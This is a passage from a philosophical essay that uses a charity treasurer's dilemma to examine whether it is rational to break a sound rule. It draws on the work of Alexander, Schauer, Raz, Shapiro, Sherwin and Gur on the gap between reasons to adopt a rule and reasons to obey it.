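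It is also easier to judge that the rule is good than to judge when to break it. To see that the rule is good, the treasurer needs to know roughly how often loans go wrong and what the bad ones cost, which she could learn from a count of past loans. To break it well, she has to pick out which loans are safe. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about lotteries. Some tickets win, but nobody can justifiably buy one because they believe it will win. A person with no idea which ticket will win can still work out from the odds that buying tickets loses money.

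So an agent can be reliable about rules and unreliable about cases, but its rules can be wrong too. A treasurer who writes her own rules may leave herself a convenient exception, and one mistake in a rule affects every case it covers. A rule may also be out of date. Suppose the charity banned borrowing when it had £400 in the bank and a weekend's delay would have left people hungry. The charity had good reasons, but it knew less then about a £40,000 fund than the present treasurer does. Alexander accepts that rule-makers make mistakes but still thinks their decisions need some finality, because the results would be worse without it.

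### Learning which findings to trust

Some people may be good at recognising exceptions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studies judges who decide on bail with the help of an algorithm and can override its recommendations. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

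*Man and machine* (2026), a paper on artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, discusses a study of 62 judges. When a machine-learning model was given additional information, it became better at predicting the decisions of judges who outperformed and worse at predicting those of judges who underperformed. The better judges may have been picking out the relevant parts of the extra information, although the sample is small.

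The judge, like the treasurer, has a guide that is generally good and believes that it is wrong this time. The cases differ in that an algorithm's recommendation can vary from one defendant to the next, unlike a blunt rule, and a judge who overrides it breaks no promise or law. The findings suggest that Moore was too pessimistic in advising everyone never to make an exception. But they should not reassure any particular treasurer, because the judges in the 90% presumably thought that their overrides were good too.

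She won't quickly learn from ordinary experience which group she belongs to. If one in ten of the loans she thinks safe goes wrong, there is a 59% chance that her first five will all go well. She also never finds out what would have happened to the money she refused to lend. A safer method would be to keep a notebook. Each time she thinks she has found a safe loan, she writes down her reasons, leaves the fund alone, and checks later whether the money to repay it would have arrived on time. After some years she would know, without having risked the fund, how often she is wrong when she thinks a loan is safe.

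The treasurer needs a check that doesn't depend on the judgement she is testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* discusses a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude are right only half the time. Many philosophers think that she should set her calculation aside and be only as confident as she can expect to be reliable, which here means no more than about 50% sure. She can't conclude from the gauges that her answer is right and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia, because she would be relying on the reasoning that is in doubt. For the same reason, the treasurer can't show that she is impartial by explaining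 how safe the loan is, and her notebook wouldn't help if she entered a loan as a success just because she had thought it safe.

### The agent who knows

Aisha's calculation was correct, and philosophers disagree about what follows. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others think she should stay confident that she has enough fuel, because her evidence still supports it, while doubting that her reasoning was sound. Another group thinks she should dismiss the doubt. Critics of both views reply that it would be shockingly irresponsible to set off for Hawaii with a plane full of passengers.

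If Aisha's defenders are right, a treasurer who has reasoned correctly may know that a loan is safe even though people in her position are often wrong. Their critics would require her to find independent grounds for trusting her judgement first. Sometimes she has such grounds, such as a notebook that shows hundreds of reports and no false ones, or written confirmation from the bank that her savings will be available on Monday. In other cases an agent could hardly be mistaken, as when a driver waiting at a red light in open desert can see that the road is empty for two miles in each direction.

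The argument from error weakens as the agent becomes more reliable. When reports were right 15% of the time, the gain had to be more than 5.5 times the loss to justify borrowing. At 90%, it had to be more than about a ninth of the loss, and when the treasurer knows that the loan is better, any gain is enough. The argument therefore supports a strong rule of thumb. Under such a rule, she might have to wait a day, consult someone with no interest in the matter, or ignore her own calculations whenever a friend is asking. But the rule no longer applies once she knows that it is wrong in this case.

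Smart accepts that a utilitarian may keep a rule against her own calculations when she suspects they are biased. He compares her to a sailor who keeps to the almanac because he may have made a mistake in his arithmetic.

Someone could object that an agent can't follow the instruction "drop the rule when you know that it is wrong", because knowing feels the same as being mistakenly sure, so in practice she will drop the rule whenever she is sure. If gains and losses are equal and 85% of reports are false, a treasurer who never borrows will do better over the years than one who borrows whenever she is sure. That is a good reason for the charity to appoint someone who never borrows, and for Yudkowsky to word his rule as he does. On Friday, however, other treasurers' mistakes matter to this treasurer only as evidence that she may be making one herself. If she has allowed for this and the loan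 is still better, their mistakes give her no further reason to refuse it.

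## The gap between reasons to adopt a rule and reasons to obey it

The charity has good reason to want a treasurer who never borrows, but a treasurer who knows that Friday's loan is better has good reason to borrow. The legal theorist Larry Alexander uses "the gap" to name this difference between what we have reason to make a rule require and what we have reason to do. In his 1991 article, he argues that the gap is the central problem of law and that any plausible legal system will contain it.

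### Right to forbid, right to disobey, right to punish

Alexander's argument judges three acts separately by their results: making the rule, breaking it, and responding to the breach.

The trustees, who make the rule, know that a ban on borrowing forbids some good loans, but it may still be the best rule available, as the earlier example of twenty loans showed.

The treasurer is deciding about only one loan on Friday, and her decision does not determine what other treasurers will do or what she will do about the other nineteen. If she knows that this loan is one of the good ones, and has taken into account any damage to the rule, she should make the loan.

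Alexander thinks that when the trustees find out, their best response could be an unannounced policy of letting off every treasurer who was right to borrow, letting off only some of them, or announcing that anyone who borrows will lose the post, however good the loan. Suppose letting this treasurer off would encourage one more bad loan somewhere, at a cost of £10,000, while losing her would cost the charity £3,000. The trustees should then dismiss her for borrowing, even though she was right to do it. Alexander accepts that it may be good to punish people "for breaking morally good rules for morally good reasons".

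This is consistent, because the three acts have different results. In *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, a tribute to Schauer, Alexander (2026) recalls a case they had discussed. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the United States Supreme Court held that the Constitution excluded Black people from citizenship and protected slavery. Abraham Lincoln denied that he had to accept the Court's reasoning. Alexander and Schauer generally favoured deference to the Court, but they thought it consistent to hold that the Court was right to demand Lincoln's obedience and that Lincoln was right to refuse it.

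Alexander does call the situation "highly unstable". He describes it as a rejection of what the philosopher Rolf Sartorius called the Reflection Principle, roughly the idea that our judgement about punishing an act should match our judgement about the act itself. If the loan was right, then it can't be right to dismiss the treasurer for making it. The principle may help explain why Alexander's officials found it hard to punish justified breaches.

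The treasurer's reasoning also applies to the trustees. A trustee who is supposed to dismiss every borrower can ask whether dismissing this one would do the most good. Sometimes it won't, and then she should break the policy, and someone else may be right to punish her for that. Each level of enforcement depends on someone who will carry out the policy even when that does harm. In a small charity, the same person may even make, break and enforce the rule. A treasurer who helped to write the ban would have to think that she was right to forbid the loan, is right to make it, and would be right to vote for her own dismissal.

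Alexander can accept all four claims that created a problem for the treasurer. He gives up the hope that she could be rational, clear-sighted and reliable at the same time.

### Schauer's two positions

Schauer described two ways of deciding that give rules some weight without making them absolute. One is rule-sensitive particularism, judging each case on its merits but counting the value of the rule. The other is presumptive positivism, following the rule unless there is a very strong reason not to. (Legal positivists, in Schauer's sense, think that law is a limited set of norms, distinct from morality in general.) Schauer thought that presumptive positivism described American judges fairly well. They often apply a rule when its answer is slightly wrong and set it aside when the answer is badly wrong.

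Suppose Friday's loan would do £500 of good, the risk to the fund counts as a £50 loss, and the breach would do £150 of damage to the rule. A rule-sensitive treasurer calculates a net gain of £300 and makes the loan. Her method therefore does not close the gap, because the trustees are still right to forbid a loan that she is right to make.

Presumptive positivism adds a fixed weight in favour of the rule. If the weight is £1,000, she must refuse a loan that would bring a gain of only £300. Alexander objects that the extra £1,000 does not represent any harm from the loan, because she has already counted all its costs, including the damage to the rule. She would be giving up a £300 gain and getting nothing in return. According to Harvard Law School's report of a lecture he gave there, he accepts that the presumption narrows the gap. If the money would pay for an operation worth £5,000, a flat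 ban would forbid the loan but the presumption would permit it. The conflict remains for every gain between £0 and £1,000.

If the trustees tried to close the gap by writing rule-sensitive particularism into the rule, it would read "never borrow unless borrowing is better, counting the damage to this rule". This rule would never require the wrong act, but there would be no damage to count. The £150 in the treasurer's calculation was the harm done by breaking a ban, and a better loan doesn't break a rule that permits every better loan. Treasurers would be back to judging each loan for themselves, which is why Alexander thinks such a rule nearly useless. Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, grants that it might work, but only for people who know everything and never reason badly.

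A rule can be presumptive and still forbid most of what an absolute rule would, as "never borrow unless the gain is over £1,000" does with loans. But Alexander points out that people who decide rule-sensitively will break a presumptive rule more readily than an absolute one, because there is less to damage. Suppose a loan is worth £100 before counting any harm to the rule. If breaking the absolute ban does £150 of harm to it and breaking the presumptive rule does only £60, the loan will seem worth taking under the presumptive rule but not under the ban.

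Postema (1991), in *Positivism, I Presume?*, doubts that Schauer has two distinct positions. If the extra weight reflects the real value of having the rule, a rule-sensitive person has already counted it, and both methods lead to the same decisions. Schauer, in *The Rules of Jurisprudence*, replied that a person can fix the weight in advance and refuse to adjust it. A rule-sensitive treasurer who is sure that nobody will find out about a loan will reduce the £150 she counts against it to almost nothing. Another treasurer, who has noticed that she underestimates how easily one breach leads to the next, might decide to count £1,000 against every loan, even when the reasons for doing so seem not to apply. Schauer also imagines an official who must obey unless obedience would produce horrors like those behind the Nuremberg trials. Her rule is only presumptive, but she will not make the same decisions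 as someone who weighs each case afresh.

Schauer is right that the methods differ, but that difference gives the treasurer no reason to prefer the fixed weight on Friday. She fixed it because she tends to misjudge, and in an exception case she has not misjudged. Schauer concedes that someone who chooses the weight herself would give rules only the weight she thinks they deserve in the case at hand. The difference between the methods matters most when somebody else imposes the presumption on her.

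For this reason Schauer doesn't present his view as a way out. He agrees with Alexander that the gap is "essentially unbridgeable", and he calls it the "asymmetry of authority", meaning that it can be rational to impose a rule that it would be irrational to obey. He asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes ten. It could not be immoral for the person designing the procedure. But if a judge knows that her case is one of the six, the comparison doesn't explain why she should make the mistake.

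### Could the whole rule unravel?

If the treasurer broke her rule only in exception cases, the charity might not mind much, but Alexander thinks the damage could spread. According to Almeida Ribeiro's *Between Legality and Anarchy* (2018), Alexander argues that rule-sensitive particularism works only if most other people are "rule fetishists". If everyone decides case by case, rules become less effective. People then have less reason to follow them, so they break them more often, and the process ends in anarchy.

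An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a region has many charities, and that each year every treasurer has one chance to make a loan. The values of these loans are spread evenly between £0 and £1,000. While all treasurers keep the ban, a breach does £800 of damage to public trust in charities. The treasurers then start to decide case by case. They lend when a loan is worth more than £800, so 80% of them keep the ban. Donors know how treasurers now decide, and trust them less. A breach then has less trust to damage, so the damage falls in proportion, to £640. The next year 64% keep the ban, the year after that 51%, and by the tenth year only 11%. This happens without anyone miscalculating, because donors are responding to the way treasurers decide, which no single loan changes.

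The result depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. One is that the damage shrinks towards nothing as more people break the rule. Suppose instead that £300 of the £800 is harm to the treasurer's own charity, which does not depend on what other treasurers do. The share who keep the ban still starts at 80%, but it falls to 70%, then 65%, and settles at 60%.

Another assumption is that everyone decides case by case. If half the treasurers always keep the ban, overall compliance settles at about 83%, because their loyalty preserves enough trust to give the others a reason to comply two-thirds of the time. A rule can therefore survive when many people decide case by case, though it may need some who always keep it.

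People must also know how others decide. Hurd, whose essay defends the "law-abiding anarchist", says we often have reason to follow rules because others rely on us to do so. She admits that this reason would disappear if people took her view seriously and stopped relying on one another's obedience. But she is "reasonably sure" that the irrational habit of giving rules too much authority will survive academic criticism. She is probably right, but this means one of her reasons for keeping rules depends on other people rejecting her theory.

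How much this gap matters also depends on the kind of rule. Drivers who keep left because others do gain nothing by switching sides, so it does no harm if they all know that each would switch if that were better. On the lawn that recovers from fifty crossings a day, walkers who decide case by case will make the fifty harmless crossings and then have a stronger reason to keep off. The treasurer's rule is more fragile, because donors want to rely on her not to judge each loan for herself.

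Finally, the unravelling matters only if people make mistakes. Alexander says in *The deceptive nature of rules* that deciding case by case destroys a rule's benefits when enough decisions are wrong to offset the gains from justified breaches. Alexander also said at Harvard that "omniscient gods" need no law except "do the right thing". If treasurers always judged loans correctly, the ban could lapse and the charity might lose little.

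So the argument shows that a rule can collapse even when no one acts wrongly, judged by results, but not that all rules collapse once people understand them. The rules most at risk are those that, like the treasurer's, exist to make people trustworthy.

### Accepting the gap, managing it or closing it

Hurd accepts the conclusion that troubles Alexander. She thinks people should act on the balance of reasons, and that if breaking a rule is better overall, the breach itself matters no more than "the breaking of a stick". She does not expect chaos, because the balance usually favours compliance. Besides reliance and the need for advice, she mentions the danger of setting a bad example. Parents who jaywalk when alone use the crossing when they are with their children, who can't yet judge when the road is safe. A democratic decision can be worth obeying for the sake of peace even when it is mistaken.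 Rules also help people coordinate, and treating like cases alike has some value. If she gives her son a cookie, that is a reason to give her daughter one, even if giving him one was a mistake.

Hurd's critics reply that people who reopen every rule will break rules more often than they should. Hurd does not really deny this. She answers that the risk of a wrongful breach on another day is irrelevant to whether a breach is right today, and that she would rather her children made their own mistakes than lived with those of an authority. This is a consistent answer to the treasurer's question about Friday, and it tells her to make the loan. It is less attractive to the trustees, because a treasurer's mistakes, though her own in Hurd's sense, leave other people hungry. Schauer presses this point, saying that moral philosophers attend too much to what an agent should do and too little to what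 others should do about the harm she may cause.

Almeida Ribeiro, a judge of Portugal's Constitutional Court, thinks the gap is real but manageable. He distinguishes two kinds of reason for following a rule against one's own judgement. If the rule-maker is legitimate or expert, we have what Joseph Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. This reason holds only while the rule-maker remains legitimate or expert. Certainty and equal treatment instead add weight in favour of following the rule, and a serious enough injustice can outweigh them. His example is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court refused to let a man inherit from someone he had killed, although the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. Legislatures write such rules with ordinary cases in mind, so the court could reasonably doubt the legislature's expertise about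 this one.

Almeida Ribeiro expects Alexander to reply that a rule open to exceptions like this is not a rule. Almeida Ribeiro answers that legal reasoning can be complicated without being unpredictable, and that rules don't settle the matter or are overridden in a tolerable fraction of cases. Matthew Franck, who responded to Alexander's Harvard lecture, similarly suspected that the gap is more of a problem in theory than in practice.

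At two conferences of American bankruptcy judges, Alexander described three cases in which applying the rules would seem particularly unfair and asked the judges what they would do. At both conferences, about half said they would follow the rules and half said they would not. This was an informal poll on cases chosen to be difficult, so it does not show how often such cases arise. It does suggest that the result in such a case may depend on which judge hears it. A legal system can tolerate that if the cases are rare, but the treasurer still has to decide the exception case in front of her.

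Others think the gap can be closed. James Stoner, another respondent at Harvard, considers rule-sensitive particularism the most promising way to do it. Katz and Sandroni (2018), in *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, offer what they call unexpected reasons to think it might yet be closed. A successful argument would have to show either that the trustees could write a rule that protects the fund without ever forbidding a better act, or that the treasurer has a reason to refuse on Friday that her calculation left out. But Alexander writes in his 2026 tribute that neither he nor Schauer ever saw a solution, and that he still does not see one.

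### Why punishment does not solve the problem

Threats change what it is rational to do, so the trustees might use them to make obedience rational. Schauer considers two ways to do this. The trustees could punish every breach, including those that turn out for the best. American courts do something similar when they exclude evidence the police obtained illegally, even if the search turned out to be worthwhile. Schauer thinks this would deter people but that officials would struggle to carry it out. Alternatively, the trustees could punish only breaches that turn out badly, but very severely. Nobody would then have to dismiss a treasurer for a good loan, and a treasurer with any doubt about a loan would be afraid to make it.

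The penalty would have to be very large. Suppose a treasurer thinks there is a 99% chance that a loan will do £500 of good and a 1% chance that it will lose £10,000. She expects a net gain of £395. If she cares about a pound of penalty as much as a pound of good, the penalty for a bad loan must exceed £39,500 to stop her. If she is certain that the loan will do good, no penalty will stop her unless she fears that the trustees will judge it differently. The scheme therefore works worst on people who are wrongly certain that a loan will do good.

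Alexander shares the worry that too many people would break rules because they wrongly believed they were justified. He also thinks that punishing honest mistakes comes uncomfortably close to punishing people who are not at fault. Hurd disagrees. She would punish mistaken breaches but not justified ones, because she thinks someone who breaks a rule wrongly has given too much weight to her own interests or too little to other people's.

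Postema objects that the threat of dismissal makes the treasurer weigh something that has no bearing on whether the loan is a good one. He compares a decision made under such pressure to one made by tossing a coin, which we would dislike even if it gave the right answer just as often. And if it is wrong for someone to give up her own judgement, as Schauer assumes for the sake of argument, it is at least questionable to design an institution that makes her do so.

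Even an effective threat only moves the gap from the treasurer to the trustees. Sherwin points out that a threat is credible only if officials are willing to punish breaches that may have been justified. The trustees then have a rule of their own, "dismiss anyone who borrows", and they will face cases where breaking it would be better.

Alexander also mentions the strategy of letting people misunderstand the rule. Rule-makers know that a rule is an imperfect means to an end, but it works best if the people under it believe it identifies the right act in every case. He calls this a lie, "loosely, but deliberately", and adds that in practice it is closer to a half-conscious self-deception, since we both make our rules and live under them. The strategy might keep other treasurers from borrowing, but this treasurer already knows that her rule forbids some good loans, including Friday's.

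## Rules as reasons to ignore other reasons, and rules as limits on choice

The threat of dismissal gives the treasurer one more thing to weigh on Friday, and a good enough loan can outweigh it. A friend's request to leave the money alone would work the same way. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an order from someone with authority is different because it gives her both a reason to obey and a reason not to act on some of the considerations she would otherwise have weighed.

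### Reasons about reasons

A *first-order reason* counts for or against doing something. The neighbour's place on the course is a first-order reason to lend her the money, and the small risk to the fund is a first-order reason not to. A *second-order reason* is a reason to act, or not to act, on a first-order reason. Raz's *exclusionary reasons* are second-order reasons not to act on certain other reasons.

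In *Requiem for a Concept* (2023), the legal philosopher Michael Moore quotes one of Raz's examples. A commanding officer orders a soldier, Jeremy, to take a civilian's van. Jeremy becomes convinced that the reasons against obeying outweigh the reasons for it. But he believes that soldiers must obey lawful orders whatever their merits, so he thinks it is not his place to act on his own assessment of all the reasons.

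Raz called what Jeremy has a "protected reason", which combines a first-order reason to obey with an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons against obeying. A protected reason need not be especially strong. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch, which gives way if an elderly relative urgently needs help. But the promise may still defeat the appeal of a quiet afternoon at home, however great, because it excludes reasons of that sort.

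Suppose the trustees' ban gives the treasurer a protected reason. Breaking the ban would do only £150 of damage, as in the earlier example, and the loan would do £500 of good. The ban can still prevail, because she is not supposed to act on the good the loan would do. Raz can therefore accept that she knows the loan is better. He denies claim 4, that a rational agent always does what it knows best serves its aims. In his view, a rational agent sometimes acts only on the reasons that no rule excludes.

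### When to let someone else decide

This is attractive only if there is a good reason to treat the trustees' ban in this way. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to another person's. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, summarises Raz's answer, which is that you may be more likely to do what you already ought to do if you let someone else decide. Raz calls this the "normal justification thesis". He adds that directives should be based on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them, and that on some matters, though presumably not looking after a charity's money, it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well.

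Raz uses an arbitrator as his model. Two people in a dispute agree to accept her decision. She considers the reasons on both sides, and her ruling then replaces them. If one of the parties weighed the ruling alongside the original reasons, he would count those reasons twice, since she had already counted them. Her ruling binds the parties even if she weighed the reasons badly. Otherwise they would have to settle the dispute themselves to find out whether to accept her ruling.

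If gains and losses were equal, the treasurers in the earlier example of 10,000 chances to borrow would meet Raz's condition, because they would do the better thing more often by keeping the ban than by following their own judgement.

But that is a fact about the ban, and the treasurer is asking about one loan. Raz himself says that what justifies a rule does not in itself justify the act the rule requires. It justifies giving someone the power to make the rule, and so justifies the act only indirectly. Hass, in *The Opaqueness of Rules*, thinks this position is inconsistent, because an indirect justification is still a justification. He concludes that legal rules can only restate reasons people already have. If he is right, the ban gives the treasurer no new reason, and the reasons she already has favour the loan.

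### Seeing a reason without acting on it

Raz argues that a rational person can set aside a reason she can see is decisive, because an exclusionary reason bars her from acting on certain reasons but not from thinking about them. Someone may go through the arguments for amusement or as an exercise, provided he doesn't trust his judgement enough to act on it. The treasurer thinks about excluded reasons without acting on them when she keeps her notebook of loans she hasn't made. She could also show the trustees her notes and ask them to change the ban.

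So exclusion does not require the treasurer to deceive herself. But Raz also accepts that an excluded reason still counts towards which act is best. Suppose she means to send the neighbour £2,000 of her own money, forgets that she can't withdraw it until Monday, and clicks on the charity's account by mistake. She has not acted on an excluded reason, and by luck she has done what all the reasons together supported. Raz discusses lucky mistakes like this and accepts this description of them. On his account, then, her motive is a large part of what makes the deliberate loan wrong.

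Moore thinks this misdescribes most rules. Commanders and lawmakers usually care whether people do as they are told, not why. Some rules do restrict motives. A landlord, for example, may be free to evict a tenant for no reason, but not to punish the tenant for reporting him to the authorities. The trustees' ban isn't one of these rules, because they want the £40,000 to be in the bank whatever the treasurer's motives for leaving it there.

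Moore also denies that a rule can stop a good reason from counting towards what is right, though many people believe that promises and laws do this. He thinks valid reasons always "count for what they count for". He allows only that advice and our own past decisions sometimes give us reason to stop deliberating. A forecast of rain is evidence about how a picnic will go, though it doesn't make the picnic any worse, and a person who trusts the forecaster need not study the clouds herself. If the treasurer treated the ban like a forecast, it would be a rule of thumb, which she could ignore once she knew that Friday was going to be dry.

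*The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons* poses a dilemma for Raz. If "exclusion" means that a reason drops out completely, examples are very hard to find. If it means anything weaker, it looks the same as one reason outweighing another. Jeremy's case seems to be an example of complete exclusion, but it seems less like one if the van is an ambulance with a patient in it. Raz could say that Jeremy's orders don't exclude a reason of that kind, just as Heuer's lunch promise doesn't exclude the relative's need, but then somebody has to decide which reasons an order excludes.

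Raz's view is also uncomfortable because it can rule out acting on motives we would normally admire, such as the treasurer's concern for her neighbour. If Raz is right, she should feel sorry for her neighbour but not act on it, at least with the charity's money. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* argues that excluding moral reasons conflicts with an attractive account of moral motivation, which closely connects what people have most reason to do, what moves them and what they deserve praise for.

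### Clear mistakes and great ones

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz considered whether a directive might stop binding people when it is clearly wrong. He took no position on whether authority has this limit, but argued that it could still function with it, because a clear mistake is not the same as a large one. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which is not a whole number, and gets a whole number. The total may be only slightly off, but anyone can see that it is wrong without redoing the sum. Another total might be off by thousands, and nobody would know without checking it line by line.

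If the trustees told the treasurer to pay an electricity bill of £1,200 and the bill was for £120, she could see the mistake without reconsidering anything the trustees had decided. But to find out that Friday's loan was better than leaving the money alone, she had to redo the comparison of her neighbour's lost year with the charity's bills, her own savings and the effects on the rule. An exception for clear mistakes would therefore not let her borrow, and it need not bring back case-by-case judgement.

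Allowing an exception for clear mistakes would bring the problem back if she could decide for herself which mistakes were clear. A loan to a friend is likely to look obviously safe to her, for the same reasons that her findings about friends were so unreliable. The exception works only for mistakes that a stranger with no interest in the loan would spot at once.

A mistake can be great without being clear. Suppose a treasurer can tell only by careful calculation that a loan would save someone's life. If Raz allowed exceptions only for clear mistakes, she would have to refuse the loan. *Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* argues, against Raz, that weightier reasons can defeat a legitimate directive even when the directive excludes them. That seems right about the life-saving loan, but a treasurer who accepts this view has to estimate how weighty the excluded reasons are before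 she can know whether to ignore them.

Case-by-case judgement can also return when the treasurer asks whether the trustees' authority covers the case. Bustamante (2021) discusses Margaret Martin's objection that the two halves of Raz's theory conflict. Citizens are supposed to exclude the first-order reasons from their deliberation, but they can't tell whether an authority is legitimate without considering those same reasons. A partial answer is that the treasurer can judge the ban by its record, using a count of past loans, without considering Friday's loan.

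But whether the ban meets Raz's condition depends on which cases she counts. Suppose that in 200 of the 10,000 cases, the bank had confirmed in writing that the money to repay the loan would arrive on time. Borrowing was better in 80 of these, so the ban was right in only 120, or 60%, while the treasurers judged 190 correctly, or 95%. The ban therefore meets Raz's condition for the 10,000 cases but not for these 200. If she can narrow the class this far, she can narrow it further, to cases like Friday's, where the ban is always wrong because she knows that borrowing is better.

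Raz needs a reason to stop the narrowing. Ease of recognition might supply one, since a treasurer can check for a letter from the bank more reliably than she can check whether she "knows" something. That is a good argument for writing the letter into the rule, but it doesn't help with a treasurer who really does know. If the ban has no authority over her in such cases, Raz's theory becomes a careful version of the argument from error, and it denies claim 3, that she knows the loan is better. If the ban still binds her, he does deny claim 4, but she can ask why her performance in other cases should settle this one.

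According to Sherwin's *Legality and Rationality* (2014), Raz also thinks that an authority's rule excludes only the reasons the authority relied on in making it. If the trustees considered short loans to people in need and banned them anyway, the treasurer must ignore the neighbour's need, but if they never considered such loans, that need may still count. Sherwin calls it "something of a mystery" how this would work in practice. It would also make the treasurer's duty on Friday depend on what the trustees had in mind when they made the rule.

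### Shapiro's rejection of the choice

Everyone so far has assumed that the treasurer can choose on Friday whether to borrow. Shapiro calls this the "autonomy assumption" and thinks it is false. In his view, a treasurer who has really adopted the ban has constrained her future self and is not free to borrow. So she doesn't need a reason for choosing to comply, and she isn't irrational for failing to borrow, because she couldn't have done it.

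Shapiro's argument in *Rules and Practical Reasoning* draws on the theory of sequential choice, which studies how people should choose when they will have to choose again later. He argues that people commonly adopt rules for situations in which they couldn't rationally expect to follow them if they stayed free to break them. The treasurer can foresee that on some days a loan will be better, and that she would then make it if she were free and rational. Adopting the ban would be pointless unless it took away that freedom. Shapiro concludes that if rules do not constrain people, we have to accept that people behave irrationally on a massive scale.

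Shapiro would amend claim 4 to say that a rational agent does what it knows is best among the acts still open to it. On this view, borrowing is no longer open to her once she adopts the ban.

The treasurer does seem able to borrow the money, however. She has the password, and the transfer would take a minute. If the bank required a second signature, she would be unable to take the money, but the bank would be stopping her, and it would also stop a treasurer who had never adopted a rule.

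"Not able" could mean that she can't bring herself to do it. Sherwin notes that Shapiro has suggested psychological mechanisms, such as repressing the emotions people ordinarily feel when they see a mistake being made. Many people are similarly unable to pick up a spider, though they have the strength to do it. But Shapiro also says that people who have bound themselves by a rule may sometimes be required to abandon it, and nobody can be required to do the impossible. If the treasurer would borrow to save a life, she is also physically able to borrow on Friday. Her inability would have to depend on what is at stake, like that of a man who is too afraid of heights to cross a bridge for the view but would cross it to escape a fire.

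That kind of inability is real, and some treasurers may have it. But many people adopt rules against borrowing or second helpings and then break them, so the constraint would come from the particular treasurer's psychology. It would excuse her compliance without making it rational, as would an upbringing that made her feel sick at the thought of touching the fund.

Shapiro's later work suggests that the agent is unable to borrow *rationally*. As Sherwin reconstructs the argument, an act is rationally possible only if the agent has a reason for it. Committing to a plan replaces the reasons the agent weighed in choosing it with a reason to carry it out. The agent can no longer use the old reasons to depart from the plan, so departing from it is not rationally possible.

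The claim that a commitment uses up reasons is doubtful. The neighbour's need is still there on Friday, and the treasurer can describe it. When she adopted the ban, she didn't weigh her own savings or the date when she can withdraw them, so her decision can't have used them up. The power to use up our own reasons would be useful, but that doesn't show that we have it. Sherwin credits Raz with the same point about promises, that the desirability of being able to create reasons cannot prove that we can create them.

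### The duty to look at the evidence

Sherwin also denies that it is rational to follow a rule when it appears to require the wrong outcome, though she accepts that it may be rational to commit oneself to following the rule in all or most of the cases it covers. Being rational includes forming one's beliefs responsibly, which requires paying attention to evidence. A treasurer who regarded the question as closed would have to leave the bank's letter about her savings unopened, or read it and carry on as if she hadn't. Sherwin doesn't think the commitment itself gives the treasurer any reason to do this. If donors have relied on the commitment, their reliance is a reason, but in an exception case the treasurer has already counted it.

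This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the treasurer should keep her rule by not thinking about it. It is less of a problem for Raz, who lets her read the letter and believe what it says. She could believe exactly what the evidence supports, including that the loan is better, and still leave the money alone. To show this is irrational, Sherwin needs a principle about action as well as one about belief, and the obvious candidate is claim 4.

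Sherwin also thinks that officials with authority to overrule a rule are probably better placed to judge whether it is justified than individuals, who may be badly informed and distracted by the facts in front of them. So a treasurer who takes the evidence seriously might telephone the chair of the trustees before five o'clock. If the chair agrees to the loan, the treasurer does not have to break the rule, but if nobody answers, she still has to decide whether to break it.

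In *Temporally Extended Practical Rationality and the Ethics of Belief*, Sherwin concludes that people manage "only by being imperfectly irrational", and she does not claim to have solved the problem. Shapiro regarded widespread irrationality as an absurd result that his theory avoids, but Sherwin thinks that result is roughly true. Like Alexander, she can accept all four claims, because she doesn't expect people who keep their rules to be fully rational.

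### Gur's disposition to comply

Noam Gur looks for a position between Raz's exclusion and the ordinary weighing of reasons. His book *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons* (2018) mainly concerns legal systems that pass a minimum threshold, with lawmakers who are reasonably well informed and reasonably fit to make moral judgements. In the chapter *The Dispositional Model Expounded*, he argues that a legal system that is reasonably just and works well gives people reasons to adopt a disposition to comply with it. These reasons are different from reasons to do any particular act the law requires. The disposition is "overridable", so strong enough reasons can overcome it.

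In her Jotwell review of the book, the legal philosopher Barbara Levenbook explains that Gur sees the problem as partly one of motivation, so he thinks the solution must also address motivation. The law-abiding attitude he proposes is therefore settled and "reasonably stable", and it moves people to act. Someone who has it is already inclined to obey when a law seems not to fit the case.

The treasurer's charity is not a legal system, but she could have a similar attitude towards its rules. She would see the good in Friday's loan and feel drawn to it, but not strongly enough to break the ban. She would break it if the money would save a life. This is close to Shapiro's constraint once we allow that she might break the rule in an emergency, but Gur does not have to say that she is unable to borrow.

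The agent's disposition may lead to the same decisions as Schauer's presumption. But Alexander objects that the presumption's extra weight represents no actual harm. Gur can avoid this objection because the disposition affects how readily the agent acts on the result of her calculation, rather than adding another item to it.

If the treasurer's own estimate of the gain can overcome the disposition, her biases can affect her decision again. The disposition protects her better if only something obvious, such as an ambulance at the door, can overcome it. A person can have a disposition like that without having worked out its limits, just as most people would break a shop window to reach a trapped child without having worked out when breaking a window is justified.

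Vassiliou (2022), in *The Normativity of Law*, objects that Gur criticises weighing only as a method of making decisions. Weighing could be a poor method and still be the right account of what people ought to do. The objection also applies to the treasurer's case. Gur has given her a good reason to become someone who does not easily break rules. By making that disposition overridable, he has also softened claim 1, since the best results may come from a rule that binds firmly but not completely. But claim 4 stands unless he can show that it is rational to act from a good disposition when a better act is available. Until he does, the treasurer has no reason to refuse at ten to five on Friday beyond those she has already counted.

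## Whether a rational agent can carry out a plan it would now reject

Several theorists of rational choice have tried to show that it can be rational to act on a useful disposition even when a better act is available. They start from cases where an agent judges everything correctly but still does worse because it is free to choose. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) presents the purest of these cases.

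### The toxin puzzle

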